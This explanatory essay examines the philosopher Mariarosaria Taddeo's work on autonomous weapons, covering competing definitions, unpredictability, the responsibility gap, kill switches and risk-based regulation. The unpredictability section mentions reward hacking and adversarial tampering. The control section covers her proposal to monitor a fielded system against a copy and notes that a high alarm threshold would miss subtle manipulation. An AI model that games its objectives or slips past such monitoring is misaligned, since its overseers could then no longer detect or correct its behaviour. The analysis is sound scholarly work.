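# Mariarosaria Taddeo on military AI, autonomous weapons and AI arms races

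## Taddeo's role and what counts as an autonomous weapon

Mariarosaria Taddeo is a philosopher and Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at the University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute. She writes and speaks about how liberal democracies should use artificial intelligence (AI) in defence, from intelligence analysis and cyber operations to weapons that choose their own targets. Oxford University Press published her book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in December 2024, and an Italian edition, *Codice di guerra*, followed in August 2025. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector* (2025), she said the book gathers about sixteen years of work. She also said that defence officials had wanted a single approach to ethics, so that those buying equipment and those running cyber policy would not each invent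 their own.

Taddeo does not campaign against military AI. In Taddeo and Sutcliffe's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), an interview with the same title as her book, she called it reckless to discard the technology in the present international climate. But she said democracies must not use it in ways that violate the rights they are defending, because they would then "defeat themselves".

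### The ethics panel and the research money

Taddeo also advises the British Ministry of Defence. The ministry set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society. The panel comments on policy but cannot make decisions. The ministry also funds part of Taddeo's research through its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). She declared this funding to a House of Lords committee on 27 April 2023, calling it a "clear, but not secret, conflict of interest", in evidence published as *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (House of Lords, 2023). Dstl also paid for a project she led on the governance of military AI, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's project page *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*.

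The declaration came in response to questions about the panel from Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. He asked how the ministry had chosen the members, whether anyone had asked them about their interests, and whether the academics among them took government money. He could find no record of what the panel had advised or what effect its advice had. He also saw a contradiction in the ministry's 2022 policy paper, which said that the panel advised on the safe development of AI but had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

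Taddeo replied that she had played no part in selecting members and that the ministry should answer for the process. She defended the mixed membership, provided that no interest dominated, and agreed that the panel's records and procedures should be more open, a point she said came up at every meeting. She did not accept that the policy paper contradicted itself. The ministry had convened the panel to comment on draft ethical principles, her comments had often concerned wording, and autonomous weapons had not been on the agenda. She also wanted a body of experts to turn the principles into working criteria, and "a panel with a stick" that could review or veto what the ministry does.

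Papers that a campaign group obtained under freedom of information law support her account of the meetings. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) reported that independent members had repeatedly pressed for openness while the Ministry of Defence refused to release the minutes. Five months after the hearing, the ministry agreed to publish them, according to its *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2023). The panel also met less often than planned. The ministry had intended to settle into a quarterly cycle, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), which would have meant nearly twenty meetings by the end of 2025. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that the eleventh meeting took place that December, with Taddeo present, and that members again asked to meet more often.

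No ethics panel with enforcement powers has appeared. In June 2026 the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced an AI Expert Advisory Group "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel, but named no members and mentioned no power of veto. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) describes the new group as the panel's replacement.

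The Dstl funding is a fair reason to read Taddeo's defence of the panel with some care. Its influence is harder to detect in her account of autonomous weapons, where she criticises the ministry's own definition more sharply than any other.

### The ethical and legal yardstick

Taddeo judges military AI by just war theory, the ethical tradition that sets conditions for going to war and for conduct within it. She traces it to Cicero and Thomas Aquinas and treats it as the foundation of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three of its principles recur in her work. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and target only combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. These principles can conflict, and Taddeo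 warned on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that treating military necessity as absolute would override the other two. Alexander Blanchard, her frequent co-author, told the House of Lords that a state defending itself against attack remains bound by the same rules of conduct.

Most people in the debate accept these principles but disagree about whether a machine can comply with them. They also disagree about whether compliance would be enough, because some critics hold that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity however accurate the machine is. Resolving either disagreement requires some agreement about which machines count as autonomous weapons, and governments have not reached one.

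### The charge of cynical definitions

Taddeo told the Lords that states had defined autonomous weapons "cynically". She argued that governments set the threshold for autonomy so high, at "almost sci-fi requirements", that nothing they build or plan to build can meet it. In her view, this lets them deny having autonomous weapons while they design and test machines that choose and attack targets but go by another name. It also leads the public to conclude that the subject is a fantasy.

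Her example of such a requirement is that a machine understand what its users intend. This wording comes from Britain, where military doctrine from 2018 described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A British statement to a UN meeting in 2016 went further, requiring the machine to understand what a commander wants and why. A different Lords committee had already found this "clearly out of step" with other countries' definitions, as Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reported. The roboticist Noel Sharkey similarly complained to Army Technology that in robotics "autonomous" just means that a computer program controls a robot with sensors, and that the ministry had borrowed a sense of the word related to free will.

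Taddeo and Blanchard make the argument most fully in their 2022 academic paper, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which collects twelve official definitions from ten states, NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Four of these show how much the definitions differ.

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | What follows |
|---|---|---|
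| United Kingdom, 2018 | It understands higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action | No existing weapon qualifies |
| China, 2018 | It is lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations | A weapon with an off switch does not qualify |
| United States, 2012 | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Weapons that an operator supervises and can override still qualify |
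| ICRC, 2016 | It can select and attack targets without human intervention | Some existing weapons qualify |

China's definition of lethal autonomous weapons lists five features. A ban on weapons with all five would forbid very little that is now lawful, because international humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Taddeo and Blanchard note that China has supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons while defining them this narrowly.

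The comparison supports Taddeo's charge against Britain, China and France, but not against states in general. France's 2016 definition described "future systems" with no link at all to the chain of command, whereas the American definition, the oldest of the four, covers weapons already in service. A definition alone also cannot prove cynicism, which is a matter of motive. The 2022 article is more careful on this point than her evidence to Parliament. It attributes the disagreement to conceptual confusion as well as political interest, and acknowledges that a futuristic definition might be an attempt to set limits before the technology arrives.

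Better evidence of motive came in February 2024, when ministers responded to the Lords committee's recommendation that Britain adopt a definition close to the American one. In the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), they refused to adopt any definition, explaining that others in the debate treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty ban, and that this threatened British defence interests at a time of Russian aggression. This comes close to openly stating what Taddeo had alleged, that a government's wish to preserve its freedom of action shapes what it will say about definitions. A state with no definition no longer relies on a high threshold for what counts as an autonomous weapon, but it remains just as free to build such systems.

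### The definition Taddeo and Blanchard propose

Their alternative borrows from computer science. An artificial agent has internal states, meaning its configuration at a given moment, such as the values and weights in a neural network. It also has transition rules, which govern how one state gives way to the next. On Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, an autonomous weapon system is an artificial agent that meets these conditions:

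- It can, at the very minimum, change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention.
- Its users deploy it to exert physical force against an object or a person.
- To that end it can "identify, select or attack the target" without another agent's intervention.

An autonomous weapon system may also, but need not, be able to change its own transition rules, which is what the authors mean by adapting or learning. A lethal autonomous weapon system is one whose goal is to use force against human beings.

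The authors deliberately leave human control out of the conditions. Several governments treat autonomy as the absence of control, which the authors think is a mistake, because a machine can be capable of acting alone while a person watches it, limits it or stands ready to stop it. How much control people should keep is then a moral and political question that an engineering description cannot settle. The authors therefore call their definition value-neutral, meaning that labelling something an autonomous weapon does not in itself condemn it.

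A landmine pursues no goal and explodes because somebody steps on it, so Taddeo and Blanchard class it as automatic and exclude it from their definition of autonomous weapons. Their definition settles the case more clearly than the American wording, under which one could argue that an armed mine "selects" whoever steps on it. Weapons outside the definition can still be prohibited, and Taddeo mentioned landmines to the Lords as an example of automatic weapons that are not allowed.

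Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles and aircraft, is harder to classify. It can fire without a human decision about each target. Lord Hamilton of Epsom raised it at the hearing with Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, who had called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Coyle first said she would ban Phalanx if it targeted humans, then corrected herself, saying that it works within narrow limits of time and space, its crew can switch it off, and it does not learn. The 2022 article does not discuss Phalanx, but it gives the example of a sensor that detects an incoming object and a program that fires to destroy it, and it counts rule-based systems as autonomous, so Phalanx would count too. A critic could reply that a sensor that triggers a shot is not so different from a pressure plate that triggers a mine. The authors' best answer would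 be that the gun pursues a goal and corrects its aim as the target moves, but elsewhere they describe adjustment to feedback as a mark of merely automated machines, which makes their line between automated and autonomous weapons less sharp than they claim.

The word "or" in the third condition is also a problem because, read literally, it makes the definition include a missile whose target a human chose. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former soldier, described such a missile to the committee. A person launches it with target data already loaded, and it then recognises and homes in on the target by itself.

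Blanchard told the Lords that a UN report had identified the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, as the first autonomous weapon used in war. This is evidently the Libyan case that Taddeo dates to 2021, the year of the report, although the fighting took place in 2020. But operators can turn the drone's autonomous functions on and off, and nobody has established whether they were on at the time. Blanchard added that manufacturers tend to advertise such products as fully autonomous because it helps sales, then revise the description when the publicity turns bad.

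The proposed definition avoids the factual dispute because it depends on what a machine can do. The Kargu-2 qualifies whether or not its autonomous mode is switched on. The Ministry of Defence's strongest objection to definitions of this type is that a ban built on one could outlaw a system for its potential, even if its owners never let it act autonomously. That is a reason not to use the definition alone as the text of a prohibition, but a much weaker reason not to use it, as the authors intend, to decide which weapons deserve scrutiny. Taddeo herself told the Lords that "what makes the difference" is whether a person was in the loop when the weapon was used.

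The same distinction helps explain her claim that autonomous weapons are already here. In the interview with Sutcliffe she said that both sides in Ukraine had used them, but also that a human operator was "still, somehow, in the loop". Sir Chris Deverell, a retired British general who appeared with her on the podcast in March 2025, described less autonomy, saying that pilots steered most of the drones and many others simply flew to a set of coordinates. The two accounts are compatible if "autonomous" describes a capability, but a listener who takes the word to mean "acting alone" will hear a stronger claim than the evidence supported at the time. More direct evidence came in June 2026, when *New Scientist* quoted a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry about a test, two years earlier, of fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area.

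### Why learning matters more to her than autonomy

In response to the Phalanx example, Taddeo told the Lords that autonomy was only part of the problem. Armed forces have long had weapons that fire by themselves. She is troubled by "the learning ability and the adaptive behaviour" of the newer ones, because a system that revises its own rules can do things that neither its designer nor its user intended. Only two of the twelve official definitions, the French and the Chinese, mention learning. Taddeo and Blanchard consider the omission a serious gap even in the American and ICRC definitions, which they otherwise think are the most comprehensive.

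This affects weapons reviews. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but a machine that keeps learning after the check is no longer the one the lawyers examined. Blanchard told the Lords that the US Department of Defense requires a new review after a "substantial" change to a system, but that the department has not explained what counts as substantial.

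There are two reasons to doubt that learning should be so central to the definition of an autonomous weapon. First, Coyle defined a killer robot as a process in which sensors gather information, a computer matches it to a target profile, and force follows with no human step in between, and that process does not require learning. Second, someone who objects to the process on grounds of human dignity will object equally to a machine that never learns.

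The other doubt is technical. Developers can train a target-recognition program on thousands of images and then freeze it before launch. Such a program does not adapt in the field, so it lacks the optional feature in the 2022 definition, but it may still mistake a tractor for a tank in conditions its training data did not cover. Taddeo told the Lords that unpredictable behaviour also comes from unforeseen surroundings and from enemies who tamper with the system, and both can affect a weapon that is no longer learning.

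## Unpredictability, responsibility and control, from weapons to generative AI

Taddeo calls this unpredictability the predictability problem, and it is her central claim about military AI. She told the House of Lords committee that it comes from the model's technical features as well as from unforeseen surroundings and hostile tampering.

Her academic work with Blanchard explains how this happens. Neural networks are harder to predict than decision trees, which reach a result through a series of explicit tests. A learning program may also maximise the score its designers set for it without achieving what they wanted, a failure called reward hacking. Even a reliable machine can be unpredictable in unfamiliar surroundings. The operators of a drone mapping unexplored tunnels may know exactly how it reacts to an obstacle and still not know what it will do, because they do not know what it will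 meet. An adversary can also cause a program to misidentify an object with high confidence by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. There are too many possible alterations to test for all of them.

Lord Lisvane, the committee's chair, asked whether better knowledge of these systems would make so much caution unnecessary. Taddeo answered that the caution came from knowing the technology's limits well, and that its unpredictability was "intrinsic to the technology itself". The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom she cited on the podcast with Sir Chris Deverell, had already written in 1960 that learning machines might develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmer".

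Taddeo's claim is more modest in her academic work. She and Blanchard say that it is logically possible to predict everything a system might do in a given setting, but that there are too many variables and interactions for anyone to do so in practice. They also accept that a system is much more predictable in a setting that its users fully control. Their argument shows that no amount of testing can rule out every surprise, but not how often surprises happen, and engineers might make them much rarer.

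### Deverell's reply

Deverell made a similar point on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast. He accepted that some unpredictability is inherent in AI, citing move 37, which no human had anticipated when the program AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol. But he thought the problem was "getting easier over time" because of better testing, better guardrails and better interpretability tools, which help engineers see how a model reaches its outputs. He added that models are also becoming more powerful, which makes the problem harder. He compared military AI with the driverless taxis of California and Arizona, where people have accepted some risk of accidents, partly because the cars may eventually prove safer than human drivers.

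He then proposed a thought experiment in which a system has a 99% chance of identifying and locating the right target, a 99% chance of choosing the appropriate weapon, and a 99% chance of striking in compliance with the law of armed conflict. He asked why armed forces should not use a system at that level of confidence or higher.

If the three chances are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 97% of the time, so roughly three attacks in a hundred go wrong. Deverell said such weapons would, by his definition, be better than humans, but he gave no figure for human performance. The percentages would also have to come from tests. Tests are a guide only to similar conditions, and an enemy will look for conditions in which the weapon fails. Deliberate manipulation is therefore the most serious difficulty for Deverell's argument, more serious than the oddities of any particular model.

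Schwarz (2026) raises a different objection in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, arguing that people should ask whether present practice is leading to a more violent future, instead of what would make a weapon legally compliant. A weapon that is lawful in almost every attack could still lead to more violence if it made attacks cheaper and more frequent.

Taddeo agreed with much of what Deverell said. She accepted that some unpredictability will remain and said the question was which risks a society is willing to take. In her view, the remaining risk is so serious because of its effect on responsibility.

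### The responsibility gap

Her argument about responsibility has three premises and a conclusion:

1. War can keep its moral limits only if individuals answer for the wrongs committed in it.
2. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if it traces back to their intentions.
3. A learning system can do things that no designer, developer or user intended.
4. Some of the harm such a system causes will therefore have no morally responsible author. This is the responsibility gap.

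She told the Lords that the way companies build AI widens the gap, because the work passes through a large and changing network of engineers. Their decisions may each be harmless but combine into a harmful result that none of them intended.

She relies on the Nuremberg judgment of 1946 for the first premise. In the interview with Taddeo and Sutcliffe, she quoted its statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The judges were rejecting the defence that only states can break international law. Their statement supports Taddeo's view that a guilty person must not hide behind an institution or a machine. It gives less support to the idea that someone must be guilty of every wrongful death in war. A guided bomb with a faulty fin may kill civilians without anyone deserving blame, and few people conclude that guided bombs are immoral.

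An essay from Oxford's Uehiro Centre uses this comparison to argue against the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who made a well-known version of the gap argument in 2007. It argues that when the kind of lethal autonomous weapon people most often imagine commits a war crime, at least one human is usually morally responsible. It accepts that responsibility for some accidents is less clear, but does not consider this a reason to prefer guns and missiles.

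The second premise is the weakest. People often blame one another for harm that nobody intended. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian did not mean to, but is to blame for taking a risk that any adult should have recognised. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that negligence covers failures that people could and should have prevented, whereas a learning system may do something unexpected while working as its engineers designed it to. In their view, it would be unfair to blame an officer for an outcome that nobody could have foreseen from the available information.

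But negligence does not require anyone to foresee the exact outcome. A driver can be negligent without knowing which pedestrian will step into the road. Similarly, an officer who sends a weapon into a city knowing that it sometimes misidentifies targets knows what kind of harm may follow. Taddeo insists that unpredictability is a permanent and well-understood feature of the technology, which makes ignorance harder to accept as an excuse and strengthens the grounds for blaming anyone who disregards that unpredictability.

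Command responsibility raises a similar difficulty. Under this doctrine, a superior with effective control over subordinates answers for their crimes if he or she knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The superior need not have intended them. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an essay from the technology-ethics institute IEET, argues that such doctrines could help because law has long dealt with people who direct the acts of others.

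Taddeo and Blanchard answer that the doctrine presupposes control, which a commander lacks over behaviour that nobody can foresee. They add that knowledge of a weapon's risks tends to become less detailed as it passes up the chain of command, so the person with the most authority may understand the weapon least. These are good reasons not to blame a commander automatically, but they do not excuse one who could have decided not to launch the weapon, because that decision is a form of control over whether anyone is harmed.

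### A test case from Zaporizhzhia

A strike in Ukraine on 6 July 2026 shows why the second premise matters. Yildirim reported in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (2026) that an AI-guided Russian drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia when it crashed into a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. The civilians were not its target, so if moral responsibility requires an intention to bring about the outcome, these deaths may fall into the responsibility gap.

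Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, nevertheless thinks that a war crime probably took place, because treating all fuel canisters as targets disregards the difference between military and civilian property. People made that choice and the decision to release the drones over a city. A standard of recklessness would identify them as responsible where a strict test of intention might not. Taddeo's critics face harder cases than this one, since a drone that hits a wall has made a fairly ordinary navigation error rather than devised a new strategy that baffled its programmers.

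Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten fully autonomous drones killed at least two combatants in a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, and quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. Whoever launches a weapon on those terms clearly intends the deaths, even without choosing the victims. The moral problem is distinction, because a civilian in the area would have been in the same danger. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that new rules must reach beyond individual human intent, which is one way to accept Taddeo's worry while giving up her second premise.

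### The moral gambit

In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard published their own proposal for closing the gap. They set a demanding standard called meaningful moral responsibility. Praise or blame must go fairly to people who played a key part in what happened, and those people must accept it as a judgement on their own character. Rank alone is not enough, because a general who takes responsibility merely by holding office may be a scapegoat. Blaming a whole organisation also fails to meet the standard, because many of its members never shared the relevant intention.

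Their solution is a "moral gambit", in which the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does. They know that it may do something unforeseen, and hope that nothing unwanted happens. They must accept this responsibility voluntarily, so a superior cannot order them to, and it cannot come automatically with a job.

Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that this gambit can be permissible for non-lethal autonomous weapons, provided armed forces reduce the risk of accidental deaths as far as possible. Armed forces would also have to buy systems whose workings people can interpret, train those who decide on their use, record how each system was developed, and set up audits and procedures for redress. Taddeo and Blanchard leave it to further work to determine how much risk of accidental death is acceptable.

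Taddeo and Blanchard reject the gambit for lethal autonomous weapons, even when somebody is willing to make it, because it gambles with other people's lives. An unpredictable weapon aimed at people cannot give civilians the immunity that the principle of distinction requires. Soldiers are a harder case, since many theorists hold that combatants give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that combatants do so on the understanding that an enemy will kill them deliberately and under shared rules, and that a death caused by a machine's unintended behaviour breaks that understanding. Their conclusion rests on unpredictability in choosing and attacking human targets, so it would be harder to defend if the improvements Deverell hopes for came about.

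Taddeo and Blanchard define lethal weapons by their purpose, so a system that its users deploy to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal even if it may kill someone. By this definition, the Zaporizhzhia drone was a non-lethal weapon, because it was aiming at propane tanks. Taddeo and Blanchard could still condemn the strike, because sending explosives towards a petrol station in a city does not minimise the risk of accidental deaths. But their moral objection would then rest mostly on the condition that this risk be minimised, and very little on whether the weapon counts as non-lethal.

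The gambit is also in some tension with the argument that made it necessary. If a person can become responsible for unintended outcomes by knowingly accepting a risk, then responsibility does not require an intention to bring about each outcome. It is unclear why the person's acceptance should matter so much, since a reckless driver cannot escape blame by declining to accept it. The gambit makes more sense as a condition on deployment, under which nobody should use a weapon if no informed person is willing to answer for what it may do. Even then, an army that runs on orders will find it hard to guarantee that officers are free to refuse.

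Critics also doubt that armed forces would enforce such a scheme. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake but announced in December that it would punish nobody. People had chosen the target, so machine autonomy did not complicate the question of blame. Taddeo and Blanchard set legal responsibility aside, but a person who accepts blame in advance risks little if no consequences follow. Strict enforcement, on the other hand, might lead officers to avoid useful systems, because they would answer for the harm of using them but not for the harm of holding back.

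### Control as the ability to notice and stop

Taddeo argues that people cannot fully control a system they cannot fully predict. When Sutcliffe asked in their interview about the difficulty of knowing who pressed the button, she said it mattered more whether people can unplug a system "in a timely and effective way" once they realise it is making a mistake. This requires staff with enough training to recognise the mistake and enough time and autonomy to intervene. She admitted that control is very hard to define and that the concept needs more work.

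Her emphasis is useful because it shows that human approval is often a formality. A soldier who presses a button after two seconds, with no independent information and no real freedom to refuse, has caused the attack without controlling it. A supervisor who can see what the machine is doing and halt it may have more control, even if he or she never presses anything.

Taddeo told the Lords that an override and a kill switch were essential. But operators need to know when to use them, and she warned that a skilled attacker may alter a system's behaviour just enough to gain an advantage without its owners noticing. Checks before deployment are therefore not enough. She proposed running a copy of the fielded system under controlled conditions and comparing the two, with an alarm to alert operators if their behaviour diverges by more than a set amount. She also recommended adversarial training,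 in which AI systems compete against one another before deployment to become harder to fool.

Baroness Doocey, a member of the committee, first took the idea to mean sending a second weapon after the first. After Taddeo explained it again, Doocey said she understood but was not sure she agreed. Taddeo conceded that the comparison would come too late for some weapons, because nobody can intervene after launch, but said it might prevent the next weapon from going wrong.

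The comparison also has a technical weakness. A system that learns in the field should diverge from a copy with different experiences, so an alarm might result from tampering, useful learning or unfamiliar surroundings. An alarm threshold high enough to avoid many false alarms would miss the subtle manipulation that worries Taddeo most.

Both the switch and the comparison also depend on communication with the weapon. Deverell described how jamming in Ukraine cut the link between pilots and their drones, and how Russian forces responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Autonomy is another way around jamming, and it is most attractive where no signal can reach the drone, including a signal to stop. Limits built into the weapon, such as a fixed area or an automatic expiry time, would still work if the link were lost, but they restrict the damage without letting anyone correct a particular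 error.

Maoz (2026), in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata*, raises a more basic objection, that human intervention in AI-based war is an illusion because people do not fully understand how AI works inside. This goes too far if it means that nobody can ever spot an error. An analyst can discover that a supposed barracks is a school without knowing anything about neural networks, but needs another source of information and enough time to consult it. Taddeo asks about these conditions.

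### Decision support and deference to the machine

The same conditions apply to decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Taddeo told the Lords that people without proper training, and without a policy that protects their right to disagree, may repeat what the machine suggests. She compared this to "The computer says no" and said that stress makes the problem worse. She recommended training staff and protecting those who overrule the system, and acknowledged that both cost money.

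Blanchard was more confident at first, saying he could not envisage armed forces acting on AI-generated intelligence without checking it. When Lord Lisvane, the chair, pointed out that this assumed a rather relaxed timetable, Blanchard agreed that bias and the lack of meaningful human interpretation would be a problem if the analysis fed straight into a weapon. The trend supports Lisvane's point. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, describe AI in the American and Israeli war on Iran as the latest in a long line of technologies that shorten the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it.

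In the interview with Sutcliffe, Taddeo extended the responsibility gap to decision support. The argument from missing intention works less well here, because an officer who approves a mistaken recommendation does intend to strike that target, though on a false belief. A lack of knowledge or time may excuse the officer, and those who designed the procedure may then deserve more of the blame. So her account of control explains the danger of decision support better than her account of intention does.

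### Generative AI and its suppliers

Taddeo has spoken only briefly in public about generative AI in defence. On the podcast she used the hallucinations of large language models, their confident false statements, to show that unpredictability happens every day and not only in extreme conditions. She also mentioned Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from users after its release to repeat Nazi language. A language model, by contrast, can hallucinate without learning anything new, so hallucination supports her broader claim about statistical AI but not the special importance she gives to learning after deployment. She discussed military AI in the Iran conflict with the Italian broadcaster RAI on 29 March 2026, though the Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the interview gives only its subject.

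Taddeo told Sutcliffe that OpenAI, Amazon and Google, which are behind these models, had become defence contractors, and asked whether an enemy could therefore legitimately target the people who work for them. She asked the same about Ukrainian civilians who report Russian troop movements through digital platforms, and left both questions open.

International humanitarian law partly answers these questions. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so working for a defence contractor does not make an engineer a lawful target. A building can be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Staff inside are then at risk from an attack on the building, but the attacker must still count them as civilians when weighing proportionality. An engineer who adjusts targeting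 software during an operation, or a civilian who passes on a tank's position for immediate attack, is much closer to direct participation than an engineer who trained the underlying model a year earlier.

The question has become more pressing since Taddeo raised it. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) describes data centres and software engineers in the Iran war as both enablers of military power and its most vulnerable targets. A commercial data centre may serve hospitals and armed forces at the same time, so the civilian harm from destroying it is hard to estimate.

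Staff may also have little say in how closely their work involves them in the fighting. Rosen (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Pentagon formally designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 4 March 2026, after the company refused contract language allowing "all lawful purposes". An engineer working under such broad wording may not know whether a model is helping to schedule repairs or to select targets.

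## Regulation and the question of a ban

Taddeo is willing to accept some autonomous weapon systems, but only under conditions that she thinks nobody has yet worked out. "I am not dogmatically against these weapons," she told the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), adding that she was open to compromise. In the same answer, she said she wanted to avoid an officer having to take responsibility for a weapon that he or she neither controls nor understands.

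Taddeo does not reject a ban in her evidence to the Lords or in the 2025 podcast, and some of her academic work leans towards one. In their paper on the moral gambit, she and Blanchard found no permissible way to accept responsibility in advance for lethal autonomous weapon systems, which comes close to saying that nobody should use them. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later proposal by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues including Taddeo, recommends safeguards that could range from complete prohibition to voluntary codes of conduct. Together, these sources suggest that she would regulate autonomous weapons according to their risk and prohibit only the worst of them.

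### Coyle's case for a treaty

Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, who gave evidence beside Taddeo, wanted a legally binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and any system that cannot be used with meaningful human control. She also wanted to ban weapons that use machine learning to change their own critical settings, and weapons whose targets, area or period of operation are too broad for anyone to predict the results. Other systems, such as some missile defences, would remain lawful if armed forces tested them often and used them only against military objects, in a limited area and for a limited time.

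Coyle told the committee that a swarm of machines that killed nobody could still be oppressive if it immobilised people and automated surveillance. She also expected weapons built for armies to reach police forces. She answered "No" when asked whether autonomous weapons might make the world safer and better within five years.

Coyle and Taddeo both think the present rules are inadequate, worry most about machines that learn and behave unpredictably, and would allow a weapon to fire by itself in some tightly controlled settings. They disagree about what should decide the hard cases. Coyle would prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets humans, however accurate, because she thinks delegating a decision to kill violates human dignity. Taddeo told the Lords that the level of risk depends on the context.

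Lord Hamilton pointed out a problem with Coyle's rule, which is that an aircraft attacking a ship has a human being in it. A gun that shoots down the aircraft is aimed at an object but will probably kill the pilot. The argument that aircraft are easier to identify than soldiers concerns accuracy, so anyone making the dignity argument still has to explain why a machine may kill a pilot by attacking an aircraft but may not attack a soldier in a field. Taddeo and Blanchard face the same question, because they too define lethal weapons by their intended target.

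### Under the sea and in the city

Taddeo gave submarine warfare as an example of a lower-risk setting. She said a fully autonomous weapon there might have little chance of striking indiscriminately, because few things could interfere with it. In a city, many more people and objects might affect what the weapon does. Blanchard said the owners of an autonomous submarine can be fairly sure what it has found if it meets "something big, metal and beeping" at the bottom of the ocean.

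The share of civilians on a program's target list depends heavily on how many civilians are present where it is used. Suppose a program classifies 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians correctly. In a district with 100 combatants and 9,900 civilians, it will correctly identify 99 combatants and wrongly label 99 civilians as combatants, so half the people on its target list will be civilians. In a place with no civilians, the same program would put none on the list.

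But an empty undersea environment reduces only the number of mistakes. Sinking a submarine by mistake could kill its crew, and might widen a war if the submarine belonged to a neutral or nuclear-armed state. Taddeo's example therefore needs some measure of how serious an error would be, as well as how likely it is.

### Why she wants thresholds

Lord Houghton told Taddeo that the battlefield was already heavily regulated. He proposed that external boards approve autonomous weapons whose record in repeated testing was about 99.9%, so that commanders would not have to judge the technology during a war. She agreed with the idea, but said that the boards still lacked criteria for such decisions and that officers would need to understand the weapons anyway.

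Taddeo wants engineers to help turn words such as "transparency" into measurable requirements. More transparency can make a machine less effective, and a designer given only a general instruction to be transparent does not know how much performance to give up. Societies also have to decide how much unpredictability they will accept, and reviewers need a number or a test to enforce that decision.

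A ban would need thresholds too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a spectrum, and that real weapons are unlikely to be at either end. Someone must therefore decide where the prohibited part begins. Coyle's proposed ban on systems whose effects people cannot "adequately predict" raises the same problem, so Taddeo's thresholds are as useful to supporters of a treaty as to its opponents.

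Blanchard and colleagues adapt their method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They first consider four things:

- Hazard is whatever could cause harm, such as the size of the warhead or a fault in target recognition.
- Exposure covers the people and things within reach.
- Vulnerability is what makes them easier to harm, such as being unable to leave the area.
- Response includes safeguards such as geographical limits and remote deactivation.

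They then combine the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. Their provisional ratings are as follows.

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
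| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The authors present this as a starting point, and the numbers would need a lot of work before anyone used them. A 15% chance of serious harm counts as negligible, which would be an extraordinarily lax standard for a weapon. More usefully, they would treat a low probability as a higher one when the evidence for it is weak.

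### A weapon that is 99% reliable

Deverell's imaginary weapon is a good test of this approach. It has a 99% chance of success at each of three steps, which gives about 97% overall if the steps are independent. That assumption makes little difference, because the overall chance can only range from 97%, if the failures never coincide, to 99%, if they always do.

How often armed forces use the weapon matters more. A 3% chance of major harm in one attack is rated "low" in the table. Across 100 independent attacks, the chance of major harm at least once is about 95%, which is rated "extreme". The same weapon can get either rating, so a regulator would have to specify whether a threshold applied to a single strike or a whole campaign.

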